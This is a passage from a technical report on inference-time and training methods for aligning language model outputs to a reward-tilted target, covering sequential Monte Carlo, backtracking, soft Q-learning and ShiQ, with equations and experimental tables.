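A simpler program would generate K complete responses, multiply the weights along each one, and choose among them only at the end. This method, importance sampling, works as long as the products do not vary too much. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how many responses effectively contribute to the result. With the biased estimates for a and b, it is about K/10 for 1,000 tokens, but K divided by seven billion for 10,000 tokens. Resampling during generation keeps the weights from multiplying. A few hundred partial responses are then enough for a usable result even at 10,000 tokens, because the errors at different positions in this example are unrelated.

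Resampling also corrects for value estimates that come one token late. A partial response that has just added a 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one that has just added a 0, so the late estimates still affect which responses are kept.

Resampling reduces variety, since many of the surviving responses are copies with a shared beginning. Programs therefore often resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) adds Metropolis–Hastings moves, which make the copies differ again without changing the target distribution. Without such moves, a prefix that disappears from all K responses cannot reappear.

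Beam search, which keeps only the K prefixes with the highest values, can get a lower expected reward than sampling from the target, even when the values are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* constructs a case in which the target's expected reward is close to 2/3, but beam search with exact soft values always gets a reward of 1/2. To do better on a 40-token response, it would need to keep more than 500,000 prefixes.

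#### Why wrong twists leave the normalizer unbiased

The weights also give an estimate of the target's normalizing constant:

$$\hat Z=\prod_t\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K w_t^{(k)}\Big)$$

The average of Ẑ over runs is exactly Z(x), however poor the twists are. Along a single response, the intermediate twists cancel, as the soft values do when the product telescopes. The product of the weights is therefore π_ref(y|x) exp(R/β)/q(y|x), whose average over the proposal q is Z(x). Resampling does not change this average. A partial response with weight w gets Kw/W copies on average, where W is the sum of the K weights, and Ẑ multiplies everything that follows by W/K. The product of these two factors is w, so the response contributes as much on average as if it had kept its own weight.

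Poor twists increase the variance of Ẑ and also affect the response that the program returns, which follows the target exactly only in the limit of large K. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) makes the same distinction for importance sampling, where the estimate of the normalizer is unbiased but the estimated distribution is biased for any finite number of samples. With K = 1, the program returns whatever the proposal generates.

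A twist of zero removes a prefix permanently, so *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) allows zero only where every completion has zero weight in the target. The twist can otherwise be chosen freely, and can be a simple handwritten rule, such as a bonus for partial sentences that contain words typical of the grammatical construction the user wants. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses an approximate reward model as the twist in SMC for multi-step reasoning, because the optimal twist is intractable.

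### Learning the twists by contrast

Zhao and colleagues train a twist network by comparing two distributions over prefixes at each length t: the target's, π*_t, and the one that the current twists define, π^θ_t. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_t\,\|\,\pi^\theta_t\big)$$

and gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^*_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(s)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi^\theta_t}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\psi_\theta(s)\big]\Big)$$

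Contrastive twist learning raises the twist at prefixes drawn from the target distribution and lowers it at prefixes drawn from the distribution that the current twists define. The two effects cancel when the distributions match.

The hard part is getting samples from the target. If the reference model produces suitable responses often enough, the program can generate many responses and keep the suitable ones. Otherwise, it runs SMC with the current twists and weights the finished responses by their true rewards. Truncating one finished response at every length gives a training prefix for every term of the sum. For the negative term, the program draws prefixes from a proposal and reweights them by the current twists.

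In this direction, the KL divergence is large wherever the target gives a prefix substantial probability and the twists do not, so training discourages twists that would make SMC drop good prefixes too early.

### Bounds on the normalizer

The average of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z(x), for the same reason that soft values estimated from sampled completions are too low on average. Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound, which requires an exact sample from the target. The program includes this response among the K partial responses and keeps at least one copy of it at each resampling, while treating the other K − 1 as usual. The average of log Ẑ over such runs is at least log Z(x).

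Both bounds are easy to verify for K = 1. The total weight of a response is w(y) = Z(x)π*(y|x)/q(y|x), so

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log w]=\log Z(x)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log w]=\log Z(x)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,q)$$

In the two-token example, with the reference model as the proposal, log w equals the reward. Its average is 0.88 under the reference model and 1.90 under the target, and log Z is 1.24. log Z exceeds the first average by KL(reference ‖ target) = 0.36 nats, and the second average exceeds log Z by KL(target ‖ reference) = 0.66 nats.

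As K grows, the lower and upper bounds approach log Z(x). The gap between the lower bound and log Z(x) limits the KL divergence of the returned response's distribution from the target, and the gap between log Z(x) and the upper bound limits the divergence in the other direction. If the bounds differ by 0.1 nats, the two divergences therefore add up to at most 0.1 nats.

A tight estimate of log Z(x) also makes it possible to evaluate any other model q whose probabilities are available:

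$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}-\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big]+\log Z(x)$$

This divergence is large if q often produces responses that are rare under the target. The reverse divergence, KL(π*‖q), is large if q rarely produces responses that are common under the target. Its formula flips the signs of the terms inside the average and of log Z(x), and the average is over exact samples from the target.

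### Experiments with twists

Zhao and colleagues first looked for stories from a small story-writing model that a classifier rated toxic with more than 99% confidence. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the reference model usually found none. SMC with learned twists and the reference model as its proposal eventually produced tight bounds. Using the guided decoder as the proposal gave tight bounds with K orders of magnitude smaller. Resampling then made no visible difference, so good twists in the proposal had made it unnecessary.

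Two further experiments measured how far single responses were from the target, without resampling. In the sentiment task, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the target weighted each review by a classifier's probability that it was a one-star review. In the infilling task, a model had to write 15 tokens that led up to 10 given ones. Exact samples are easy to get in this task because the program generates 25 tokens from the reference model and treats the last 10 as given, which makes the first 15 an exact sample from the target. The results are averages over 2,000 such continuations.

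The comparison included two methods that train the model's weights instead of a twist. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, minimizes KL(q‖π*). Distributional policy gradient (DPG), which Parshakova and colleagues used, minimizes KL(π*‖q). The comparison also included two other ways to train twists. SIXO learns to distinguish the target's prefixes from the reference model's, and soft Q-learning penalizes violations of the averaging equation. All figures are in nats.

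| Method | Sentiment, KL(q‖π*) | Sentiment, KL(π*‖q) | Infilling, KL(q‖π*) | Infilling, KL(π*‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 0.55 | 0.47 | 23.93 | 8.87 |
| Soft Q-learning twists | 0.94 | 0.81 | 31.35 | 14.96 |
| SIXO twists | 0.73 | 0.59 | 20.34 | 7.43 |
| FUDGE twists | 1.01 | 0.77 | 60.93 | 19.85 |
| DPG | 0.72 | 0.57 | 13.27 | 4.90 |
| PPO | 1.04 | 0.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

Contrastive twists came closest to the target on sentiment, with about half the divergence of PPO, though PPO's results varied considerably between runs. On infilling, DPG was clearly better than every twist method. PPO ranked second there in KL(q‖π*), the divergence it minimizes, but did poorly in KL(π*‖q). Its KL(π*‖q) of 14.07 nats means that a typical response from the target is more than a million times less likely under the PPO model than under the target itself. For DPG, the factor is about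 130. A similar task with toxic stories showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. PPO had the lowest KL(q‖π*), at 0.98 compared with 1.11 for contrastive twists, but a higher KL(π*‖q), at 1.32 compared with 1.07.

The experiments used small models and short texts, and the sentiment task used a single prompt. The infilling results also show that a decoder guided by learned twists can be far from the target after only 15 tokens.

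### Backtracking

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* corrects errors in a single response by sometimes deleting its last token, whereas SMC chooses among parallel responses. Its method, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), is a random walk on the tree of prefixes. From an unfinished prefix s, the walk can add a token a, with weight π_ref(a|s)ψ(sa), or remove the last token, with weight ψ(s). Each move's probability is proportional to its weight. In the version with a guarantee, the walk also stays at the current prefix half the time.

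The total weight for moving forward is g(s) times the weight for moving back. If the estimated values of the continuations are lower than the estimate at s implies, g(s) is below 1 and the walk is more likely to move back than forward. With exact values, g(s) is 1 and the two directions are equally likely.

Let the link between s and sa have strength π_ref(sa|x)ψ(sa). Dividing the strengths of the links at s by π_ref(s|x) gives the weights above. In the long run, a walk that follows links in proportion to their strength visits each prefix in proportion to the total strength of its links. A finished response y has only one link, of strength π_ref(y|x)ψ(y). If ψ(y) is the exact exp(R/β), the walk therefore visits finished responses in proportion to the tilted target, even if the values at unfinished prefixes are wrong. Those errors affect only how long the walk takes to settle.

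#### The guarantee

Suppose every estimate of exp(V/β) is within a factor of κ of the true value and the final reward is exact. To get close to the target, the walk then needs a number of steps that grows as H²κ⁴, up to logarithmic factors. At that point it is at a finished response with probability at least 1/(8κH), so the program may have to repeat the run about H times. A variant that makes the walk stay longer at finished responses reduces the total to order H² steps. The error no longer grows with length, but the walk still takes more steps than guided decoding, which needs only H.

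A fixed κ for every prefix is a strong assumption. A second theorem requires only that the errors, with overestimates and underestimates both measured as ratios, are small on average over the target's prefixes. Its guarantee is weaker: for most of the target's typical responses, the sampler does not produce them drastically less often than the target would. Its bound on the number of steps grows as H⁵.

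A low mean-squared error in the soft values does not ensure even this weaker guarantee. The paper constructs cases where the typical error is at most about β under both the reference model and the target, but any sampler that relies on these estimates without using the final reward undersamples a quarter of the target's probability mass by an exponential factor. A good regression loss on test data therefore does not guarantee that a value network will work for guided decoding.

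#### Experiments with backtracking

In the experiments, the walk stopped at the first finished response, which is faster but not covered by the theorems. One test used a transformer trained to write balanced strings of round and square brackets, mostly square ones. It had to complete an unusual prefix of 17 tokens. Each method used the same learned values and generated 3,000 completions. A step is one move of the walk or one generated token.

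| Method | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Guided decoding | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Only the two backtracking methods combined high accuracy with variety. The number of steps is roughly what theory predicts, since a walk equally likely to move forward or back needs 17² = 289 steps on average to reach depth 17. Momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, eliminated most of these steps but also most of the improvement in how well the outputs matched the target distribution.

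A test on 12 prefixes measured that match by comparing where opening brackets occurred. With exact final rewards, VGB reduced the average error from 0.39 to 0.25 and improved on guided decoding for every prefix. It needed 416 steps on average, about a third fewer than the 604 needed to draw whole responses from the reference model until one passed. Unlike VGB, that slower method samples from the target exactly.

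Results on ordinary text were more mixed. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the distribution of list lengths better than guided decoding did, but it did not do better on the mix of data types or on variety. Another task was to write a sentence without the letter "e", using a simple formula instead of a trained value network. Plain masking produced text such as "hamburgars", and GPT-4o-mini rated the VGB sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

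### When each remedy is worth its compute

If the reference model passes a test in at least a few percent of attempts, it is hard to improve on drawing whole responses until one passes, which is exact and needs no value network. When successes are rare and texts are long, this method takes impractically many draws, and *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* proves that in the worst case no sampler without information about prefixes can do much better. The number of draws depends on the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its reference probability. If the target doubles the probability of the right token at each of 100 positions, this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰. A sampler with good values needs only about two attempts per token.

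Once a value network exists, one can check with little computation whether resampling is needed by generating a few dozen guided responses and computing the product of weights for each. If the products are nearly equal, as in the toxic-story experiment, resampling has little to correct, although this check can miss good responses that the guided decoder never produces. If the products differ by moderate factors, SMC with a few dozen partial responses is the natural remedy. Using K partial responses multiplies the computation by K, but they run in parallel, so the user waits little longer if the hardware has room for them.

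Backtracking makes sense when an exact final check is available and mistakes show up only later, when SMC may already have dropped every good prefix. Its steps must run sequentially, and a 1,000-token response would take about a million of them. The count depends on the number of decisions, so treating blocks of text as single actions reduces it. A ten-block response needs on the order of a hundred steps, although each step must sample and score several candidate blocks.

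A small β weakens all of these remedies, because each uses exp(V/β). If a soft value is off by 0.5 at β = 0.1, SMC may fill all K places with copies of one overrated prefix, and the factor κ⁴ in the backtracking guarantee is close to 500 million.

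## Soft Q-learning for text generation

Guided decoding, sequential Monte Carlo and backtracking leave the language model unchanged and compute values while it generates. Soft Q-learning instead learns the values during training. It fits a network whose logits are soft Q-values, so ordinary sampling from the network's softmax follows the optimal policy. The method was used in robotics and games before text, and its best-known early version for text had no reference model.

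### Ordinary Q-learning and its trouble with text

Q-learning trains a network Q_θ(s,a) to predict the total reward from choosing action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose a recorded step went from s to s′ through action a and earned r. The loss for that step is

$$\tfrac12\Big(r+\gamma\max_b Q_{\bar\theta}(s',b)-Q_\theta(s,a)\Big)^2$$

where γ is the discount factor. The label comes from a target network, Q with parameters θ̄, which is a slowly updated copy that the gradient treats as constant. The recorded steps can come from any source, because the label uses the best next action, whatever the data contain next. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method. On-policy methods learn only from samples of the current model.

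*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (Guo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes why this works badly for text. The reward is zero until the last token, so the label for every earlier token consists entirely of the network's own estimates. Information about the reward moves back one token per round of updates, so it needs at least 20 rounds to reach the first token of a 20-token response. Each update also adjusts the output for only one token out of tens of thousands. Taking the maximum also biases the labels upward. If 50,000 equally good tokens have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the largest estimate is on average more than 4 too high.

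Policy gradient methods don't need these labels, but they do need samples from the current model. An untrained model produces gibberish that gets no reward, so developers first trained the model on example texts by maximum likelihood and then fine-tuned it with rewards.

### Sequence Tutor

In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues had already applied KL-regularized Q-learning to sequences, though to melodies and molecules rather than prose. They pretrained a small recurrent network on data, kept a frozen copy as the reference model, and maximized reward minus the KL divergence from that copy. The constant they call c is β in this report.

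They compared three methods. The simplest adds the reference model's log-probability to the reward and runs ordinary Q-learning, which takes a maximum over next tokens. Ψ-learning replaces the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials and learns the logit-form Q. G-learning learns the reference-weighted Q and multiplies by the reference probabilities when it generates text. Ψ-learning and G-learning have the same optimal policy, so any difference between their results comes from training.

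In the network pretrained on 30,000 songs, 63.3% of notes were excessively repeated, and all three methods cut this to below 0.1%. But 28.7% of the notes from G-learning were out of key, compared with 0.6% from Ψ-learning. Listeners preferred the melodies from all three methods to the original network's, and liked G-learning's least of the three. The simplest method did about as well as Ψ-learning, even though its softmax sampling has no theoretical justification. On molecules, the share of valid outputs rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but a drug-likeness score fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the new molecules were simpler.

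The melody experiments don't test the tilted target, because they used a discount factor of 0.5, which reduces a reward ten notes away to 0.1% of its value. Guo and colleagues list later work by Jaques among methods that train chatbots mostly on recorded conversations, without new samples from the model.

### Logits as soft Q-values

Guo and colleagues maximize expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, with the entropy coefficient fixed at 1. Any other coefficient amounts to rescaling the reward. The optimal policy is then a plain softmax of the soft Q-values, so they let the logit ℓ_θ(s,a) serve as the Q-value. The value of a prefix follows from the same numbers:

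$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\exp\big(\ell_\theta(s,a)-V_\theta(s)\big),\qquad V_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\ell_\theta(s,a)$$

One network therefore provides both policy and value, with no change to its architecture. This relies on training the logits to be Q-values, and the logits of a model trained some other way may or may not be Q-values.

The training losses come from Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the optimal policy and value satisfy path consistency at every step and along every sequence of actions. They also prove the converse, that a policy and a value function satisfying the one-step equation everywhere must be optimal. A program can therefore train by penalizing violations. With V̄ for the value from the target network and no discounting, the single-step loss for token y_t is

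$$\tfrac12\Big(r_t+\bar V(s_{t+1})-\bar V(s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big)^2$$

where r_t is zero before the last token and the value after the last token is zero. This loss still depends on an estimate one token later. The multi-step loss adds up the one-step equations from position t to the end of the response, so the values in between cancel:

$$\tfrac12\Big(R(x,y)-\bar V(s_t)-\sum_{l\ge t}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s_l)\Big)^2$$

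Now the final reward appears in the loss for every token, including the first. Guo and colleagues train on both losses together.

Ordinary Q-learning cannot safely take this shortcut, because if a recorded response contains a bad token, its final reward is weak evidence of the reward the best token would have led to. In the soft version, a bad token also has a very negative log π*. Subtracting this term exactly offsets the lost reward, so the equation holds for both good and bad responses.

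### One loss term by hand

Take the two-token example from before, where AA and AB earn 1, BA earns 0 and BB earns 4. Suppose an untrained network and its target copy have all logits equal to zero. Every token then has probability 0.5, with logarithm −0.693, and every unfinished prefix has the value log 2 = 0.693. For the response BB, the terms are:

| Loss | Calculation | Error | Half the squared error |
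|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, first token | 0 + 0.693 − 0.693 + 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.24 |
| Single-step, second token | 4 + 0 − 0.693 + 0.693 | 4.000 | 8.00 |
| Multi-step from first token | 4 − 0.693 + 1.386 | 4.693 | 11.01 |

The single-step error at the first token would be 0.693 for A as well, so this loss does not yet favor either token. The multi-step error, averaged over the two possible endings, is 2.693 for B and 1.693 for A, so the first round of updates already favors B. Training should end with B at probability 0.911, where the multi-step error for BB is 4 − 4.111 + 0.111 = 0.

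### What the gradient changes

In both losses, the gradient passes only through log π_θ, which depends on every logit at the prefix. When the error is positive, an update raises the logit of the observed token b in proportion to the error times 1 − π_θ(b|s) and lowers every other logit in proportion to the error times that token's probability. A negative error reverses these directions. In the example, the multi-step loss raises the first-token logit of B by 2.35 times the learning rate and lowers that of A by the same amount.

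Guo and colleagues argue that this speeds up learning, since the standard Q-learning loss changes only the observed token's logit. The advantage is small at the start of training. If 50,000 tokens are equally likely, the logit of each unobserved token moves by only 1/50,000 of the error, so both kinds of update change the policy in nearly the same way. The advantage grows once the network puts high probability on a wrong token, because the update then lowers that token's logit directly. None of their baselines uses the standard soft Q-learning loss, so their experiments do not measure how much this helps.

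The same property has the drawback that the gradient through log π_θ cannot directly change the overall level of the logits at a prefix, which V̄ depends on. Adding a constant to all of those logits leaves log π_θ unchanged, so their updates sum to zero. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) identifies this constant as the one degree of freedom in Q that a policy gradient cannot determine. In their single-network version, Nachum and colleagues also send a gradient through the values, with its own learning rate. Guo and colleagues' published losses hold both values constant, so the overall level can change only indirectly, through shared weights or as the logits spread apart.

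The effect of an error in V̄(s_t) depends on where the training text comes from. On samples from the current model, the multi-step loss has on average the same gradient as a policy gradient for reward plus entropy, and V̄(s_t) affects only the noise. Similarly, Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017) prove in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* that the soft Q-learning gradient generally splits into a policy gradient and a term that fits the value. On recorded text, a wrong V̄ biases the policy. If it is far too low, every recorded response has a positive error, and training raises the probability of good and bad examples alike, much as maximum likelihood would.

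### The training loop

Guo and colleagues' algorithm starts with a network, its target copy, a reward function and, optionally, a dataset of texts. It then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of texts from the dataset.
2. Generate another batch with the current network.
3. Run both networks over all the texts to get the logits, and from them the log-probabilities and values.
4. Compute the single-step and multi-step losses from the texts' rewards.
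5. Update the network by gradient descent.
6. Move the target copy slightly toward the network, by setting θ̄ to ρθ̄ + (1 − ρ)θ.

If ρ is 0.99 and the network stays fixed, the copy closes half the gap between them in about 69 updates. The dataset supplies readable text from the start, and the network's own samples let it find responses that score higher than those in the dataset. For two of the tasks, training began with the dataset alone.

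### The experiments of 2021

The generators were tiny by current standards, transformers with three layers and 64 hidden dimensions, and most runs fit on a graphics card with 12 GB of memory. The results are of historical interest but are poor evidence about language models with billions of parameters.

#### Entailment from bad examples

The first task was to write a sentence that follows logically from a given one. Guo and colleagues chose 50,000 training pairs of low quality. A classifier gave the pairs an average entailment probability of 50%, and more than two fifths scored below 20%. The reward was the sum of the classifier's score, the generated sentence's log-likelihood under a GPT-2 model, and its word overlap with the given sentence.

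The baselines included maximum likelihood alone, maximum likelihood followed by policy gradient training, and GOLD-s, which reweights recorded data by estimated reward. The test results below are for text generated with beam search. Perplexity measures how poorly a GPT-2 model predicts the text, and the entropy of single words measures variety.

| Method | Entailment rate | Perplexity | Word entropy |
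|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 80.23% | 5.45 | 5.42 |
| GOLD-s | 79.89% | 5.50 | 5.49 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradient | 94.13% | 6.31 | 5.20 |
| Soft Q-learning, single-step loss only | 94.82% | 214.42 | 0.00 |
| Soft Q-learning, both losses | 96.21% | 8.42 | 5.58 |

With the single-step loss alone, the network produced the same one-token output for every input, and the classifier judged it entailed 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the multi-step loss helps, and it shows that useless output can have a high entailment rate. The full method scored two points higher than policy gradient training and produced more varied but less fluent text. Its sentences tend to be entailed because they omit details. For example, given a sentence about a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony, it wrote "a man is playing music".

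#### Attacks on a classifier

In the second task, the goal was to exploit the reward's weaknesses by training the network to write sentences that a popular entailment classifier would accept as following from any premise. One sentence from soft Q-learning repeated the place name "saint-pierre-et-saint-paul", and the classifier accepted it for 97.40% of test premises. The policy gradient baseline's example, "it 's .", reached 90.48%. That baseline had collapsed to a handful of outputs, and sampling more freely did not restore variety.

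#### Prompts that set a topic

In the third task, the network generated a short prompt to make a frozen, distilled GPT-2 continue a sentence with text about one of seven topics. PPLM and GeDi, the specialized baselines, instead steer the model during decoding.

| Method | Maximum prompt length | Topic accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | none | 20.68 | 13.07 |
| GeDi | none | 45.96 | 123.88 |
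| Maximum likelihood | 5 | 32.65 | 25.70 |
| Soft Q-learning, dataset only | 5 | 44.45 | 25.77 |
| Maximum likelihood, then policy gradient | 5 / 10 / 15 | 64.33 / 65.42 / 71.68 | 25.52 / 28.16 / 28.71 |
| Soft Q-learning | 5 / 10 / 15 | 60.79 / 70.58 / 74.61 | 25.94 / 26.95 / 29.10 |

Policy gradient training did best with five-token prompts, and soft Q-learning did best with ten and fifteen tokens. Each average uses one prompt per topic, so the differences between these two methods may be chance. Reward clearly helped, since soft Q-learning beat maximum likelihood by 12 points without generating any new samples during training. Generation with prompts took 0.07 seconds per sentence, compared with 1.05 for GeDi and 5.58 for PPLM. Two topics lowered GeDi's average because its tokenizer splits their names in two. The learned prompts were often nonsense, such as "macintoshintoshintoshintoshintosh"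 for computers.

#### Training from scratch on good data

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the method could learn ordinary supervised tasks without pretraining. On E2E, where the task is to write restaurant descriptions from structured data, the reward was BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human-written answers. Policy gradient training from scratch scored 0. Soft Q-learning from scratch scored 41.70, maximum likelihood 41.75, and maximum likelihood with policy gradient 42.26. Soft Q-learning therefore made reinforcement learning from scratch possible, but it did not beat maximum likelihood where good examples were available.

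They also multiplied the reward by factors from 1 to 1,000 and found soft Q-learning much less sensitive to the scale than the policy gradient baseline. This insensitivity is convenient, but it suggests that training stops far from the optimum, because multiplying the reward by 1,000 with the entropy coefficient fixed is the same as dividing β by 1,000, which should change the optimal policy drastically.

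### Putting the reference model back

Without a reference model, the optimal distribution is proportional to exp(R). Schulman and colleagues define soft Q-learning with a KL penalty toward any reference policy, and note that a uniform reference reproduces the entropy bonus up to a constant. The constant cancels when all responses have the same length. When lengths vary, the entropy bonus adds an extra reward per token compared with the KL penalty, equal to the log of the vocabulary size (log 50,000 ≈ 10.8 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens).

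In the two-token example, removing the reference model changes the optimum as follows:

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimum with entropy only | Optimum with reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.315 |
| AB | 1 | 0.40 | 0.045 | 0.315 |
| BA | 0 | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| BB | 4 | 0.02 | 0.895 | 0.317 |

Judged by the KL-regularized objective, the entropy-only optimum has J = 0.50, which is worse than the 0.88 of the unchanged reference model.

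With a vocabulary of realistic size, the entropy-only optimum is mostly noise. The published code, *soft Q learning for text generation*, rescales rewards for E2E to run from −50 to 50, so the optimum makes a response with the highest reward e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as one with the lowest. But a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about e¹⁰⁸ strings of ten tokens. If nearly all of them earn the lowest reward, sampling from the exact optimum would produce one of these strings thousands of times more often than the best response. The trained networks did not produce such noise, presumably because the recorded texts kept them near readable language.

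Guo and colleagues also used the reward to supply part of the effect of a reference model. If the reward includes w times GPT-2's log-probability of the whole response, the optimal distribution is proportional to GPT-2's probability raised to the power w, times the exponential of the remaining rewards. With w = 1, this is the tilted target with GPT-2 as the reference model and β = 1. They set the weight to 1 for entailment and 5 for the attacks, though averaging the log-likelihood over tokens or rescaling the total reward would change the effective power.

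To restore the reference model exactly, the program adds β log π_ref(y_t|s_t) to the reward for each token, as Ψ-learning does. The multi-step loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\Big(R(x,y)-\bar V(s_t)-\beta\sum_{l\ge t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid s_l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l\mid s_l)}\Big)^2,\qquad \bar V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\ell_{\bar\theta}(s,a)$$

The training loop stays the same, apart from one pass of the reference model over each text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Trust-PCL, a related loss for robot control that Nachum and colleagues published in 2018.

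The change matters most for a pretrained model. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning one with their losses was harder than training from scratch, and suspected a mismatch between maximum likelihood and soft Q-learning. The formulas show two likely causes. First, maximum likelihood does not determine the overall level of the logits, so V̄ starts at an arbitrary value. Second, if a pretrained model assigns its text an average log-probability of −2 per token, a 100-token response adds 200 to the entropy-only error, far more than a reward between −50 and 50 can. With the reference model in the loss, this second term disappears for a freshly copied model because its log-ratio is zero. The level of the logits is still arbitrary, and later methods for large pretrained models handle this in different ways.

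### RLPrompt

*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) built directly on this work and shared three of its researchers. It kept the prompt-writing task but used only the on-policy half of the algorithm. The team trained only a small layer inserted into a frozen distilled GPT-2, which generated prompts of two or five tokens for a second frozen model.

With 16 labeled examples per class, five-token prompts for RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven text classification datasets. Fine-tuning the whole model averaged 69.5%, handwritten prompts 68.6%, and a method that tunes a mix of words and numerical vectors 74.7%. Fine-tuning did better on additional datasets, many of which had more classes. In a second task, rewriting restaurant reviews to have the opposite sentiment, the prompts scored 61.4 on a joint measure of content, style and fluency. A fully fine-tuned GPT-2 scored 59.6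 and handwritten prompts 53.4.

The best prompts were again gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the network to fluent prompts, perplexity fell from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4. A reference model of ordinary English would have pulled the network toward fluent prompts. Leaving out the reference model therefore does little harm, and may even help, when the task is to generate short prompts that nobody has to read.

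Training was sensitive to the reward's scale. The program standardized the rewards for each input by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The division gives each input its own effective β. Without standardization, training collapsed easily until Deng and colleagues changed the reward range from [50, 100] to [−50, 50]. The new range is twice as wide, which halves the effective β. It is also shifted down, which does not change the exact optimum, but a network whose values start at the wrong level has to learn the offset during training.

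## Training pretrained models with soft Bellman losses

A pretrained language model supplies its own reference model, because a program can freeze a copy of the starting weights. Since 2024, several groups have fine-tuned models with billions of parameters using losses based on path consistency, with the reference model included. Write ρ_t for the log-ratio of token t, log(π_θ(y_t|s_t)/π_ref(y_t|s_t)). With a reward only at the end, the optimal policy and its soft values satisfy, from every position t of every response,

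$$V(s_t)+\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\rho_i=R(x,y)$$

Most of these methods penalize violations of this equation. They differ in where V comes from, whether they apply the penalty at every token or once per response, whether they train on stored or fresh responses, and how many responses they need for each prompt.

### Representing the Q-values

One option is to compute the Q-values with a separate network. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu et al., 2024) describes an early example, ILQL, which trains separate networks for Q and V and uses them to adjust the original model's log-probabilities during generation. Like guided decoding, such a method must run the value networks for every token it generates.

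The alternative is to read the formula for the optimal policy backwards and define Q through the language model:

$$Q_\theta(s,a)=V(s)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)}$$

The model's probabilities now determine all differences between Q-values at a prefix, leaving only one number, V(s), undetermined. After training, generating text requires only ordinary sampling from the model. Direct Q-function Optimization (DQO), by Ji and colleagues, uses this representation, writing the Q-value as β log π_θ(a|s) + V(s).

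V(s) can come from a second network or from the overall level of the logits at s. The second choice needs no extra parameters, but pretraining leaves that level arbitrary. Write v(s) for the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits at s, and v_ref(s) for the same quantity in the reference model. In a plain one-step Q-learning update, βv(s) serves as the value. For a fresh copy of the reference model, the error at an unfinished token is then

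$$\beta\,\big(v_{\rm ref}(s)-v_{\rm ref}(sa)\big)$$

This error is unrelated to the reward. If v_ref falls from 20 to 17 between two prefixes and β is 0.1, the update acts to reduce an error of 0.3 at a token that needs no correction. Such errors can occur at every position, while a reward of 0 or 1 enters only at the last one. The first updates therefore change a working language model to even out meaningless differences in v_ref, and information about the reward still has to propagate back one token at a time.

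*ShiQ* (2025), short for Shifted-Q, repairs both faults. It measures the level of the logits from the reference model's level and follows each response to its end. Without discounting, and with a reward only at the end, its loss for a response is

$$\sum_t\Big(R(x,y)-\beta\sum_{i\ge t}\rho_i-\beta\big(v_\theta(s_t)-v_{\rm ref}(s_t)\big)\Big)^2$$

For a fresh copy, every log-ratio is zero and the two levels cancel, so the error at every position is R. Training starts from the estimate V = 0 everywhere, and the arbitrary differences no longer matter. The shift does not restrict what the model can learn, because adding the same constant to all the logits at a position leaves the softmax unchanged. In the two-token example, the correct solution raises the level by the soft values, 1.237 at the prompt and 1.850 after B. *ShiQ* shows that the loss has a unique minimizer, the optimal policy, if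 the data, which may come from any source, cover every response that the reference model can produce.

Soft Policy Optimization, another method from 2025, uses a cumulative Q-parameterization, which adds up log-ratios from the start of the response instead of relying on a separate level at each prefix. In its basic form, the Q-value after token t is

$$Q_\theta(s_t,y_t)=V(x)+\beta\sum_{i\le t}\rho_i$$

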